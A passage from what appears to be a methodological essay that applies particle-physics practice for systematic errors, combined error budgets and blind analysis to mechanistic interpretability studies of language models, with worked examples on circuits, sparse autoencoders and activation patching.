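|R(a₀ + σₐ) − R(a₀ − σₐ)| / 2

Suppose a probe agrees with 90% of the labels in its test set, and a recheck suggests that 4 ± 1% of those labels are wrong. If the wrong labels are unrelated to the probe's own mistakes, the measured accuracy is A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e, where A is the true accuracy and e is the label error rate, so A = (0.90 − e)/(1 − 2e). This gives 93.5% for e = 4%, 92.6% for 3% and 94.4% for 5%, so the corrected accuracy is 93.5 ± 0.9%. The upward and downward shifts are nearly equal. In the lecture slides *Systematics*, Barlow (2025) says to hope for this, because unequal shifts may call for an asymmetric error bar.

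### The poker experiment

Unlike the label error rate, most of the choices in a study of a language model have no true value, and for these choices the procedure can change the conclusion itself. Seryakov describes how this happened to him in *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About*. He told Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, that it was playing poker against a single opponent. He gave it a poor hand (the queen of clubs and the four of diamonds) and no information about the opponent except a name. The model could fold, call or raise. Seryakov ran the prompt 400 times for each name and 1,000 times without a name, and compared how often the model raised.

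He first compared one male and one female name, found a statistically significant difference, and concluded that the model was sexist. He then tried ten names, the five most popular boys' names and the five most popular girls' names in the United States in 2024, and the pattern no longer followed sex. At a temperature of 0.7, the model played more aggressively against Charlotte and much less aggressively against Emma. At a temperature of 1, the bias shifted to other names and changed direction. The results still supported the broader conclusion that an opponent's name affects how this model bets.

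The first conclusion failed because Seryakov had counted runs rather than names as his sample. He had measured each name well, with 400 runs per name, but a claim about sex needs a sample of names, and he had tested only one male name and one female name.

The effect of temperature is less certain than he suggests. For a single name, the difference from the no-name prompt has a standard error of up to √(0.25/400 + 0.25/1,000), or 3.0 percentage points. The change in that difference between two temperatures has a standard error of up to 4.2 points, so a name can easily differ significantly at one temperature and not at the other by chance. With ten names and two temperatures, about one of the 20 comparisons should reach p < 0.05 even if names have no effect. Testing the change between temperatures directly would be more convincing than comparing two lists of significant names.

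Temperature has no true value either, so there is nothing to correct. Seryakov could narrow the claim to "at temperature 0.7, with this hand, Llama 3.1 8B raises more often against Charlotte Smith". The surname belongs in the claim because every opponent was called Smith.

### Barlow's warning about cross-checks

When a condition that should not matter changes the result, Seryakov would either add the change to the error budget or narrow the claim. Barlow regards adding it to the budget as a last resort. His guide distinguishes evaluating an uncertainty, as in the label example, from checking for a mistake. Physicists often confuse the two because both involve changing something and rerunning the analysis. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019), Barlow's later lectures, separates them by whether the physicist expects an effect and knows how far to vary the setting. If so, the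 rerun is an evaluation and the change in the result counts as uncertainty; if not, it is a check for mistakes.

A check that passes should add nothing to the error budget. Barlow caricatures the common practice, in which a physicist changes settings by arbitrary amounts until time runs out, adds up all the resulting variations, and calls the total "conservative". This penalises careful physicists, because every check they run widens their error bars. It also inflates errors in general, and as evidence Barlow points to experiments at CERN's former LEP collider, whose results agreed with each other suspiciously well. *Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes the same rule at the BaBar experiment, where passing a test for mistakes added nothing to the systematic error.

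Two analyses of the same data share most of their statistical fluctuations, so they should agree better than their error bars suggest. If the check uses a subset of the data, the uncertainty on the difference is

σ_Δ = √(σ₂² − σ₁²)

where σ₁ is the uncertainty of the full analysis and σ₂ that of the subset. Say a circuit's faithfulness is 0.80 ± 0.01 on 1,000 prompts and 0.77 ± 0.02 on the 250 of them that use one template. Then σ_Δ is 0.017 and the gap of 0.03 is 1.7 standard errors. Adding the two uncertainties in quadrature would have given 1.3, and made the template look more innocent than it is.

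When a check fails, Barlow advises looking for a mistake first in the check and then in the analysis. Sometimes the physicist then recognises a real effect. For example, a steel ruler may give different readings after lunch because the afternoon is warmer and the ruler has expanded, and the physicist can now evaluate thermal expansion properly. The discrepancy itself should go into the error budget only if none of these steps explains it.

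Barlow illustrates the danger of treating a discrepancy found in a check as an uncertainty with an energy detector whose true response is y = x + 0.3x². A physicist calibrates it between x = 0 and x = 1 with a straight line of slope 1.3, then checks the fit by fitting each half separately and gets slopes of 1.15 and 1.45. Adding an uncertainty of ±0.15 to the slope is too large a correction within the calibrated range, where the line is never off by more than about 0.05. At x = 5 it is far too small, because the line gives 6.45 instead of 12.5, an error eight times the added uncertainty. An interpretability researcher takes the same risk by finding that a circuit differs between two templates, entering the difference as an error bar and then applying the circuit to a third template.

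### An inventory for interpretability

Many choices in interpretability fit neither of Barlow's categories. For example, researchers expect the type of ablation to affect the result, so varying it isn't simply a check for mistakes. But ablation type also has no defined standard deviation. The table lists the main choices and the response that usually suits each.

| Choice | How to vary it | If the result moves |
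|---|---|---|
| Prompt set and template | Reword the prompts; draw new ones | Sample many templates, or name those tested |
| Corrupted input | Use other contrast prompts or noise levels | State the contrast as part of the claim |
| Type of ablation | Zero, mean, or values from other inputs | Name the type, or find a method that depends less on it |
| Output metric | Score the same runs in several ways | Report each score separately |
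| Layer | Repeat at other layers | Name the layer |
| Random seed | Retrain the SAE, or the model if possible | Carry the scatter as an uncertainty |
| SAE width and sparsity | Train several sizes and sparsity levels | Claim only what recurs across them |
| Model that labels features | Use a second model, new text and new examples | Carry the scatter as an uncertainty |

Changing the prompt template can change the circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) computed a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into clearly separate groups by template. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found that the grouping differs between models on the apple task, in which the model has to name the recipient. Circuits in GPT-2 Small split mainly by the order in which the names appear, those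 in Pythia-160M by finer details of wording, and those in Gemma by neither.

Whether this matters depends on whether the circuits also behave differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits on 600 prompts of one variant of a task and tested them on other variants, where they often failed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied how common the words in a copying task were and found the opposite. Its 75 circuits differed in structure, but in models above 70 million parameters, a core common to most word frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The results may differ because using rarer words changes the task less than using a new sentence structure. Running each circuit on the other variant's prompts is a more direct test of whether the circuits behave differently than counting the connections they share.

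The contrast prompts can matter as much as the prompts under study. *CircuitSteer* (2026) selects SAE features that are more active on target prompts than on contrast prompts, then uses them to steer the model. For toxic text in Gemma 2, replacing the contrast prompts with unrelated web text produced a circuit whose connections had an overlap of only 0.07 with the original's, where 1 would mean identical circuits. But the resulting steering directions still worked and were similar to the original ones, with a cosine of at least 0.60. For sycophancy, where the target prompts were multiple-choice questions, using unrelated text made the method fail completely, because the two sets of prompts then differed in question format as well as sycophancy.

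*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compared three types of ablation. Some attention heads in GPT-2 Small take over when others are removed, and the study measured how well ablating heads one at a time ranks these backups above other heads. The score, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.60 when the study set activations to zero, 0.69 when it replaced them with values from other inputs, and 0.75 when it replaced them with averages. Scores varied by less than 0.02 between samples of prompts, so an error bar from resampling would have missed most of the uncertainty. The study's own method, which ablates heads in combination, scored 0.94 to 0.97 with every type of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) had found that a well-known circuit for the apple task could score above 100% or below 0% faithfulness under other reasonable procedures.

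Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, tested the output metric by comparing a network with a simplified version of it while swapping internal values between inputs. When the swaps were mild, three metrics gave scores between 0.94 and 0.99. When each value had a 50% chance of being swapped, the share of matching predictions was 0.67, while a score based on the full output probabilities was 0.58. Both scores are valid, but they shouldn't be averaged because they measure different quantities.

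The choice of layer can determine whether there is a finding at all. In the tests of BERT against random networks, probes for parts of speech beat the null model only in the middle layers. The same function can also appear in different places when a model is retrained. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked heads that attend to the previous token in nine training runs of each of four small Pythia models. In all four models, these heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, but their position varied considerably between runs. A claim about when such heads appear may therefore hold for a new seed even if a claim about a specific numbered head does not.

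The random seed used to train an SAE affects which features it learns, even when the model stays fixed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of features were shared between seeds in SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. The TopK design depended more on the seed than the standard design did, even at the same sparsity. The results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) make this less worrying. Across models, layers and SAE sizes, the features that recurred between seeds accounted for most of the reconstruction and prediction performance. The features that did not recur mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text and had little effect individually. Together, though, they often spanned the same small subspace, which each SAE divided into different features.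 A claim about that subspace can therefore be reproducible even when a claim about one of its features is not.

Width and sparsity also affect which features an SAE learns. A larger SAE has room for more specific features, like the one for "short". Gerasimov and colleagues' result suggests using only features that recur across sizes as well as seeds.

The last entry turns out to involve more than the labelling model. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied the usual procedure, in which one language model describes a feature from example texts and another scores the description. They varied the source of the text, the random draw of examples, the describing model and the phrasing of the description. For each they calculated

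ICC = between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance)

An ICC of 1 means that a feature always gets the same score, and 0 means that the score reflects nothing lasting about the feature. When GPT-4o mini replaced Gemini Flash as the describing model, the ICC for the most stable score was 0.75 in Pythia-160M and 0.85 in Apertus-8B. When only the draw of examples changed, the ICC fell to 0.18 in Pythia-160M and 0.07 in Apertus-8B. For most of the scores, the ten best features did not reliably overlap between draws, even though average scores over all features barely changed.

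Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that these choices together account for more of the variance than the design of the SAE. That comparison depends on how widely they varied each factor, and texts ranging from Wikipedia to computer code are bound to produce more spread than three fairly similar SAE designs. This objection does not apply to the draw of examples, which is random. In Pythia, the draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance in one score, compared with less than 7% for the SAE design. They recommend repeating the scoring on several draws before comparing SAEs, and distrusting any score whose ICC is below 0.5. They always used the same scoring model and one layer per language model, so their results do not show how much the choice of scoring model or layer matters.

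### From single prompts to whole circuits

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Maxime Méloux, François Portet and Maxime Peyrard, ICML 2026) traces instability through each stage of finding a circuit. The models are GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks are the apple task, subject–verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which the model completes a date with a year later than one in the prompt.

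The first stage is calculating the effect of patching one connection on one pair of prompts. This calculation is exact, so it has no sampling error. But the effect varies from prompt to prompt, and in GPT-2 Small its standard deviation is about half its average. Edge attribution patching, the faster gradient method, generally gives smaller effects that vary more relative to their size, with a standard deviation that often exceeds the average.

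Averaging over prompts reduces this scatter. If a connection has an average effect of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10, then 100 prompts fix the average to ±0.01. That sounds adequate, but the last stage turns each average into a yes or no. With a cutoff of 0.095, this connection enters the circuit in 69% of samples and misses it in 31%. If every candidate were like this, two circuits from separate samples would share 48% of the candidates and include 90% between them. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared connections by the number that appear in either circuit, would be 0.53. (These figures are invented.)

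To measure this on real circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts in each dataset and reran the whole search on each. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The table shows the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
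| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Apple task, GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Apple task, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Apple task, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

The paper tentatively suggests that a circuit should reach 0.8 under at least 100 bootstrap samples before anyone calls it stable. Only one row passes, and its circuit has a single connection. The paper's overall averages are 0.56, 0.79 and 0.80, but they cover different sets of tasks. On the five combinations with all three tests, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

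Oddly, the bootstrap gives the lowest overlap. It is meant to imitate drawing a new dataset of the same size, so it should produce about as much variation as new datasets do. Méloux and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the mechanism itself is fairly robust. But on the apple task in Llama, the share of prompts on which the circuit disagreed with the full model also fell, from 66% to 15%. The two experiments probably differed in something else as well, perhaps the number of prompts.

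All of this is statistical uncertainty. To examine the systematic part, the researchers kept the data fixed and ran the search on Llama Instruct in seven configurations. On the greater-than task, six of the seven circuits disagreed with the full model on 19–20% of prompts, so this score gave no reason to prefer any of the six. Yet one of them shared only 3 of its 10 connections with the most typical circuit, a Jaccard index of 0.09. On the other two tasks, the circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the differences between them may reflect a failed search more than they reflect the model.

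A low Jaccard index can also exaggerate a disagreement. On the apple task in Llama, one configuration returned a circuit with 448 connections, while the most typical circuit had 7. Their index was 7/448, or 0.016, which means the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. When the researchers varied several settings at once for greater-than in GPT-2 Small, the 330 circuits drew on only 464 of the network's 32,491 connections. The circuits therefore came from roughly the same small part of the network, but only a handful of connections appeared in more than 80% of them.

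Corrupting the input with random noise at nine different strengths also changed which connections the search selected. In GPT-2 Small, the overlap was most erratic at a noise level of about 0.2. The study covers only three simple tasks and one family of search methods. It does not claim that instability proves non-identifiability, since better estimates might remove some of the instability.

### Intervals that survive monitoring

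The bootstrap assumes that the researcher collects all the data before analysing them, but many researchers watch a score as it comes in and stop when it looks convincing. An ordinary 95% interval has a one in 20 chance of missing the true value if the researcher looks once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Someone who looks after every 100 prompts has many chances to stop when the score looks convincing only by luck. Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF) replaces the ordinary interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that have at least a 95% chance of all containing the true value, however often the researcher looks.

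The researcher first declares a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. The target quantity is the average score over both distributions. For a sample of fixed size n, a standard interval extends

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

on either side of the observed average, where δ is the permitted chance of error. CIF's simplest version spreads δ over all possible sample sizes by using δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) in its place, and these terms add up to δ. With δ = 0.05 and 2,000 prompts, the half-width rises from 0.030 to 0.070, which is the price of being allowed to look at any time.

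A second version needs far fewer prompts when the scores vary little. For each possible average m, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against m before every prompt. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. CIF therefore excludes every m against which the gambler has reached 20 dollars. On circuits for the apple task in GPT-2 Small, this reduced the half-width at 2,000 prompts from about 0.070 to 0.005. After 102 prompts, the second version could certify that a circuit of 13 heads recovers at least 90% of the behaviour, while the simpler version needed 1,875.

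CIF also lets a researcher test more of the interventions that seem likely to fail. Suppose that 10% of the declared interventions are risky and fail 40% of the time, and the rest fail 5% of the time. The true failure rate is 8.5%. If the researcher makes half the tests risky ones, the unweighted failure rate is 22.5%. CIF weights each test by its declared probability divided by its actual one, which is 0.2 for risky tests and 1.8 for the others, and this brings the average back to 8.5%. The researcher has to choose each test before seeing its result, and must keep sampling partly from the declared distribution so that no weight becomes too large. In Asiaee's experiments, concentrating on likely failures sometimes found failures sooner, but it slowed the certification of explanations that were already good.

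The guarantee covers sampling, stopping and the choice of which cases to test, but not the declared distributions or the score, so the interval leaves out most of the inventory. One simplified digit-recognition network matched the original 99% of the time when each internal value had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. CIF can put a narrow interval around either figure, but it doesn't determine which kind of swap the claim should be about, and Asiaee recommends reporting several.

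Clipping scores to the range from 0% to 100% can bias their average. If a patch recovers 130% of the behaviour on one prompt and 70% on another, the average is 100% before clipping and 85% after. Adding more prompts like these narrows the confidence interval around 85% but doesn't remove the bias.

A certificate also does not identify the mechanism. Asiaee tested five circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the apple task, and CIF certified that each recovers at least 95% of the behaviour.

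## Combining the errors into one budget

Once a researcher has measured the separate errors, the next step is to combine them. The figures in the following example are invented. A researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and on a corrupted version of the prompt, then copies one attention head's output from the first run into the second. If M is the model's preference for "Paris", the head restores a fraction

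R = (M(patched) − M(corrupted)) / (M(original) − M(corrupted))

of the difference between the runs. Averaged over many prompts and several settings, R is 0.60.

| Source of error | How the researcher measured it | Size | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Resampled the prompts | 0.03 | 0.0009 |
| Prompt template | Reworded the prompts | 0.06 | 0.0036 |
| Corruption method | Swapped the landmark, or added noise | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
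| Output metric | Scored preference, or probability | 0.08 | 0.0064 |

The squares of the three systematic entries add up to 0.0200, whose square root is 0.14, so the result is 0.60 ± 0.03 (statistical) ± 0.14 (systematic). The statistical error makes up only 4% of the total sum of squares, compared with two thirds in the muon g-2 table. Using ten times as many prompts would leave the total error at 0.14, but removing the doubt about the corruption method would reduce the systematic term to 0.10.

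The size of the template entry depends on the claim. If 0.06 is the scatter between templates, it is the right entry for a claim about one new template. For a claim about the average over all templates of this kind, using nine templates drawn at random would reduce the entry to 0.06/√9, or 0.02.

### Errors that move together

Adding errors in quadrature assumes they are independent. Suppose the corruption method and the metric each have two settings, which move R up or down by the amounts in the budget.

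| Corruption | Preference score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped landmark | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Random noise | 0.58 | 0.42 |

If laboratories choose the two settings independently, all four results are equally likely, and their standard deviation is √(0.10² + 0.08²), or 0.13. But laboratories often adopt a whole pipeline at once. If everyone who swaps landmarks scores preference and everyone who adds noise scores probability, only 0.78 and 0.42 ever occur, and each is 0.18 from the centre. The general rule is

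σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

where ρ is the correlation between the errors and ρσ₁σ₂ is their covariance. With ρ = 1 the two errors add up to 0.18, and including the template raises the systematic term to 0.19. With the opposite pairing, ρ is −1 and the term falls to 0.06. A researcher who varies one setting at a time finds 0.10 and 0.08 in either case, so the separate entries can't show which total is right. The researcher should state the covariance behind the total, or print all four results so that readers can find the combination they use.

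Running every combination also reveals interactions. If the top left result were 0.90 instead of 0.78, the effect of the metric would depend on the corruption method, and two separate entries could not describe it. But eight choices with two settings each make 256 combinations, which is too many if some require retraining a sparse autoencoder. Forde and Paganini suggest measuring the main effects first and the interactions afterwards, much as physicists calculate the largest contributions to a quantity before the smaller corrections.

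Shared errors make some claims more certain. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, gives the distance between two results in units of their combined uncertainty as

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂² − 2 cov)

where u₁ and u₂ are the uncertainties and cov is the covariance. Say that a second head restores 0.40, with the same error budget as the first. Without the covariance term, the gap of 0.20 is only 1.0 standard errors. But the researcher measured both heads with the same templates, corruption methods and metrics. If their systematic errors have a correlation of 0.9, most of the error cancels in the difference, and the gap becomes 2.6 standard errors. The claim that the first head restores more than the second is then much firmer than either number.

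### Choices with only two settings

Averaged over the two metrics, R is 0.70 with a swapped landmark and 0.50 with noise. The budget's entry of 0.10 is half the difference. The usual sample standard deviation, with n − 1 in the denominator, is 0.14. Treating the two results as the ends of a uniform distribution gives 0.2/√12, or 0.06. The data don't favour any of these conventions. Even if the two methods were a random sample from a large population of methods with normally distributed results, the 95% interval for the standard deviation would run from 0.06 to 4.5.

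Neither method gives the average of 0.60, so it is better to report 0.70 for swapped landmarks and 0.50 for noise, each ± 0.03 (statistical) ± 0.10 (template and metric). The metric also has only two settings, so for consistency the report should give the full range over both choices, from 0.42 to 0.78, with ± 0.03 (statistical) ± 0.06 (template) on each of the four results. This is less tidy than 0.60 ± 0.14, but that interval runs only from 0.46 to 0.74 and excludes two of the four results.

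A range can only widen as the researcher tries more methods, so readers need the list of settings to judge it.

### Choices that change the claim

In another invented case, the two corruption methods disagree about which head matters.

| Corruption | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped landmark | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Random noise | 0.15 | 0.59 |

Suppose head A scores highest under one corruption method, at 0.61, and head B scores highest under another, at 0.59. The finding has changed from "head A restores the answer" to "head B restores the answer", but a researcher who always reports just the highest score might enter only 0.01 in the budget for the corruption method. An interval around 0.60 can't describe this error, because it only covers errors in the score and this error is in which head is named.

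The researcher can narrow the claim to "head A restores 0.61 when the landmark is swapped" and report how often A ranks first across all the settings tried. A claim about the two heads together might hold under both methods, but the researcher would have to patch both heads at once to find out, because their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

Physicists have long assessed such doubts without quantifying them. In *Uncertainty*, Beauchemin and Staley (2026) give the example of Hippolyte Fizeau, who measured the speed of light in 1849 by sending a beam through the gaps of a spinning toothed wheel to a distant mirror and back. Fizeau published no uncertainty, but he reported that the result held when he varied the optical aperture, the distance to the mirror and the speed of the wheel. He also promised colleagues the details so that they could judge for themselves.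 A list of the changes under which head A still ranks first helps readers judge that result in the same way.

### A difference that depended on the layer

In Reblitz-Richardson's comparison of two language models, the choice of layer changed a real claim. Reblitz-Richardson again patched activations between matching requests, and gave each model an asymmetry score that was positive if adding harmful content changed refusal more than removing it did. At layer 16, the score was +0.82 for Llama-3.1-8B and −0.20 for OLMo-3, a difference of +1.03 after rounding (95% interval 0.16 to 1.61). This suggested that refusal in Llama works like a latch, in that adding harmful content easily triggers refusal but removing that content does not undo it.

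Repeating the patches at other layers suggested a different explanation. Removing harmful content reduced refusal in Llama at layers 8, 12 and 14 but had almost no effect at layer 16, where it still had a clear effect in OLMo. Llama's refusal decision was apparently fixed before layer 16, so the experiment had compared Llama with a model whose decision could still be changed at that layer.

Reblitz-Richardson then measured both models at layer 12, where neither had yet decided. The scores were −0.28 in Llama (95% interval −0.47 to 0.03) and −0.54 in OLMo (−0.81 to −0.32), and the difference fell to +0.26. The paper gives no interval for this remaining difference and does not base a claim on it. If the errors in the two models are independent, combining the two published intervals gives roughly −0.03 to 0.67. Llama's interval includes zero and OLMo's does not, but that alone does not show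 that the models differ. Reblitz-Richardson warns against a similar inference elsewhere, because one effect can pass a threshold that another misses only because the experiment measured it more precisely.

Writing the drop of 0.77 into the budget as "1.03 ± 0.77" would wrongly treat layer 16 as a noisy way of measuring what layer 12 measures. Measurements at the two layers address different questions about Llama. The original interval covered sampling error, but the mistake was in the interpretation. The new value of 0.26 lies inside that interval, so checking only whether the numbers were compatible would not have revealed the mistake.

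The matched comparison is also somewhat uncertain. Layer 12 comes before the decision in both models, but perhaps not by the same distance. Two experiments also gave different values for the effect of removing harmful content from Llama at that layer, −0.11 and −0.57. Both were distinguishable from zero, as Reblitz-Richardson notes, but the fivefold gap should be explained before anyone relies on the size of the effect. Measuring the asymmetry in both models at layers 8 and 14 would show how much the +0.26 depends on the choice of layer 12.

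### Errors that nobody listed

The choice of layer was counted as a source of error only because Reblitz-Richardson thought of varying it. A budget contains only the errors somebody has thought of, and the history of physics gives an idea of how much it leaves out.

*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2002) describes two cases in which later results differed from earlier ones by several standard deviations. In 1912, Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching drops of oil in an electric field. Fifteen years later, his result turned out to be wrong by 0.6%, three times its standard deviation, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. In the second case, six measurements of a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter, all made before 1973, agreed reasonably well with each other, but later and more accurate measurements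 differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. Nobody has found anything in the experimenters' methods that explains the difference.

Cornu carefully repeated Fizeau's experiment and in 1876 reported 300,400 ± 300 km/s. The value that now defines the metre is 299,792 km/s, about two stated uncertainties lower. Beauchemin and Staley explain that the 300 was the precision Cornu had aimed for from the start. Cornu argued over about 75 pages that each source of error was too small to prevent that precision, but did not add the errors up, and errors that are each tolerable can be too large together.

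Measurements of the distance from the Earth to the Sun have an even worse record. Stigler (1996), in *Statistics and the Question of Standards*, reprints 15 values published between 1895 and 1961, and each value after the first falls outside the range stated for the previous one. If the ranges were single standard errors of similar size, each new value would have had about an even chance of falling inside, and the probability of 14 misses in a row would be roughly 1 in 30,000. In 1961, a Californian and a Soviet result differed by about 45 times their combined stated error.

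Such stories could be the worst cases. To get a more representative picture, Bailey collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity. The table gives the share of pairs that differed by more than 2 or 5 combined standard uncertainties, and the distance within which 95% of pairs agreed.

| Measurements | More than 2 apart | More than 5 apart | Distance covering 95% |
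|---|---|---|---|
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |

These figures count comparisons between measurements, and one bad measurement disagrees with every good one. If most of the outliers are isolated, 7.8% of comparisons corresponds to about 4% of measurements. The set also includes only seven constants, and the gravitational constant, whose measurements are notoriously inconsistent, accounts for part of the excess. Neither point brings the figure close to the expected one.

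Ordinary disagreements were much closer to expectation. Two measurements of a constant differed by more than one combined uncertainty in 42% of comparisons, against 32% for a bell curve, and Bailey concludes that researchers judge the typical size of their errors fairly well. But they underestimate the chance of a very large error. Better methods do not necessarily fix this. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, found that successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime came closer to the true value, but their stated uncertainties also shrank, so the errors were no smaller relative to those uncertainties.

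When Bailey could trace a large error, the cause was often something no one would have put on a list of possible errors. For five years, physicists measuring the mass of the Z boson at CERN did not know that current leaking from the rails of nearby electric trains was flowing through their accelerator's vacuum pipe and disturbing the accelerator. At the American standards institute, a ring that held radioactive samples in place slipped slowly over 35 years and spoiled several half-life measurements. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 ± 0.82 units when the true value was about 31.

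Bailey offers a model of why such errors survive. Researchers check a result by repeating it under different conditions, and a hidden error escapes if the repeats still agree. Large errors usually get caught and small ones do little harm, but a few large ones slip through by chance or because they affect every repeat equally. If errors of size t occur in proportion to 1/t^α before checking, and the researchers make N independent checks, then the chance of a published result being wrong by more than z uncertainties falls off roughly as 1/z^ν, with

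ν = N − 1 + α

For the physical constants, ν is about 1.8. If we assume α is 1, that corresponds to about two independent checks. Physicists usually make many more checks, but these share people, equipment and theory. An interpretability researcher who tests a feature five times with the same sparse autoencoder and the same prompts may likewise have made little more than one independent check.

Large, rare errors also make quadrature unreliable. The tails Bailey found are close to those of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with such heavy tails that it has no standard deviation. The widths of independent Cauchy errors add directly. If the three systematic entries in the patching budget were Cauchy widths, they would combine to 0.24 instead of 0.14.

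Shlyakhter's remedy is to multiply a stated uncertainty by a safety factor taken from the record of similar measurements. Suppose another laboratory repeats the patching experiment independently and gets the same total uncertainty, 0.14. If the errors follow a bell curve, the two results should agree to within 0.40 in 95% of cases. That margin would have to be 0.76 going by Bailey's figures for particle physics, and about 1.5 for the physical constants, which is wider than the whole scale from 0 to 1. Interpretability researchers can't yet calculate their own factor, because they seldom publish several independent measurements of the same quantity with stated uncertainties.

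## Analysing results blind

The budgets in the previous section leave out the analyst's expectations, a source of error that physicists know about but cannot measure. In *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, Barlow describes how an analysis often ends. The physicist compares the result with theory or earlier experiments. If the result disagrees, the physicist looks for a bug, probably finds one, and keeps searching and fixing until the agreement is acceptable. Every fix may be correct, but any bugs not found by then stay in the analysis.

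In an invented example, a circuit's true faithfulness is 0.60 and the researcher expects about 0.75. The code has one bug that lowers the score by 0.25 and another that raises it by 0.15, so the first result is 0.50. That looks too low, so the researcher looks for bugs, fixes the first one and gets 0.75. If the search ends there, the published score is 0.15 too high, even though the only change to the code fixed a real bug.

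Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes another way expectations can bias a result. Several values of a cutoff may be equally good in principle but give slightly different results, and a physicist who can see the results may end up choosing the value that gives the one they favour. If ten equally defensible settings give results that scatter randomly by 0.03, always picking the highest raises the reported result by about 0.05 on average.

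Roodman cites measurements of the ratio of two B meson lifetimes as possible evidence of such bias. The measurements agree so closely that chance would produce such agreement only 1.5% of the time. This does not show that any particular measurement is biased. Since physicists can't measure the bias, they try to prevent it by hiding the answer from themselves until they have finished the analysis.

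### Hidden offsets and hidden regions

In the early 1930s, Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result was proportional to the angle between the electron source and the detector, so he asked his machinist to choose an arbitrary angle near 340 degrees. Dunnington measured the angle accurately only when he was ready to publish.

Physicists now usually do this in software. In the KTeV experiment, which measured a small asymmetry between matter and antimatter, the fitting program displayed

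hidden value = s × result + C

where s was either 1 or −1 and C was a random constant. The team knew neither.

The same formula would work for the attention head in the previous section, which restored a fraction R = 0.60 of the model's preference. With s = −1 and C = 0.37, the researcher sees −0.23. If a new prompt template lowers R to 0.54, the displayed value changes to −0.17. The researcher can enter a shift of 0.06 in the error budget without knowing whether R went up or down. Because C cancels in these differences, the researcher can complete most of the budget before anyone knows the result. A comparison with a null model has to wait, because it depends on how far R is from the null's value.

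A graph can reveal the result that a blind analysis is meant to hide. The BaBar experiment compared the decays of B mesons and their antiparticles, and the difference was visible in a plot of the decay times. Roodman's team therefore flipped one of the two distributions and shifted the zero of the time axis by a secret amount. They also avoided drawing the fitted curve over the data and looked only at the differences between the curve and the data. They later realised that they could do their checks with a graph of the two distributions added together, which didn't show how the two differed.

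The muon g-2 collaboration used two layers of blinding. As Aguillard and colleagues describe, five groups analysed the muons' precession, each with its own secret software offset, so no group could steer its answer towards another's. Fermilab physicists outside the collaboration also controlled the frequency of the clock that timed the detector signals and kept its exact value secret. Near the end, the groups switched to a shared offset, still unknown to them, so they could compare results. The comparison exposed minor problems in two of the seven analyses in the final average, and fixing them changed those results by a few parts per billion. The collaboration removed the clock offset only after it had frozen every part of the measurement. Blinding does not protect against mistakes unrelated to expectations, such as the wrong sign in the earlier C_dd correction.

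Searches for rare events need a different technique because the result depends on a few events in a known region. One experiment looked for a kaon decaying into a muon and an electron, with enough data to detect one such decay in 10¹¹. Any such decays would fall in a small region of a graph of two measured quantities. The physicists hid that region, used the events around it to estimate the background, fixed their selection rules, and then looked at the hidden events. Roodman advises hiding a slightly larger region at first, so that physicists also choose the exact boundary blind. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is a test set that nobody looks at until the method is final.

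### LIGO's planted signals

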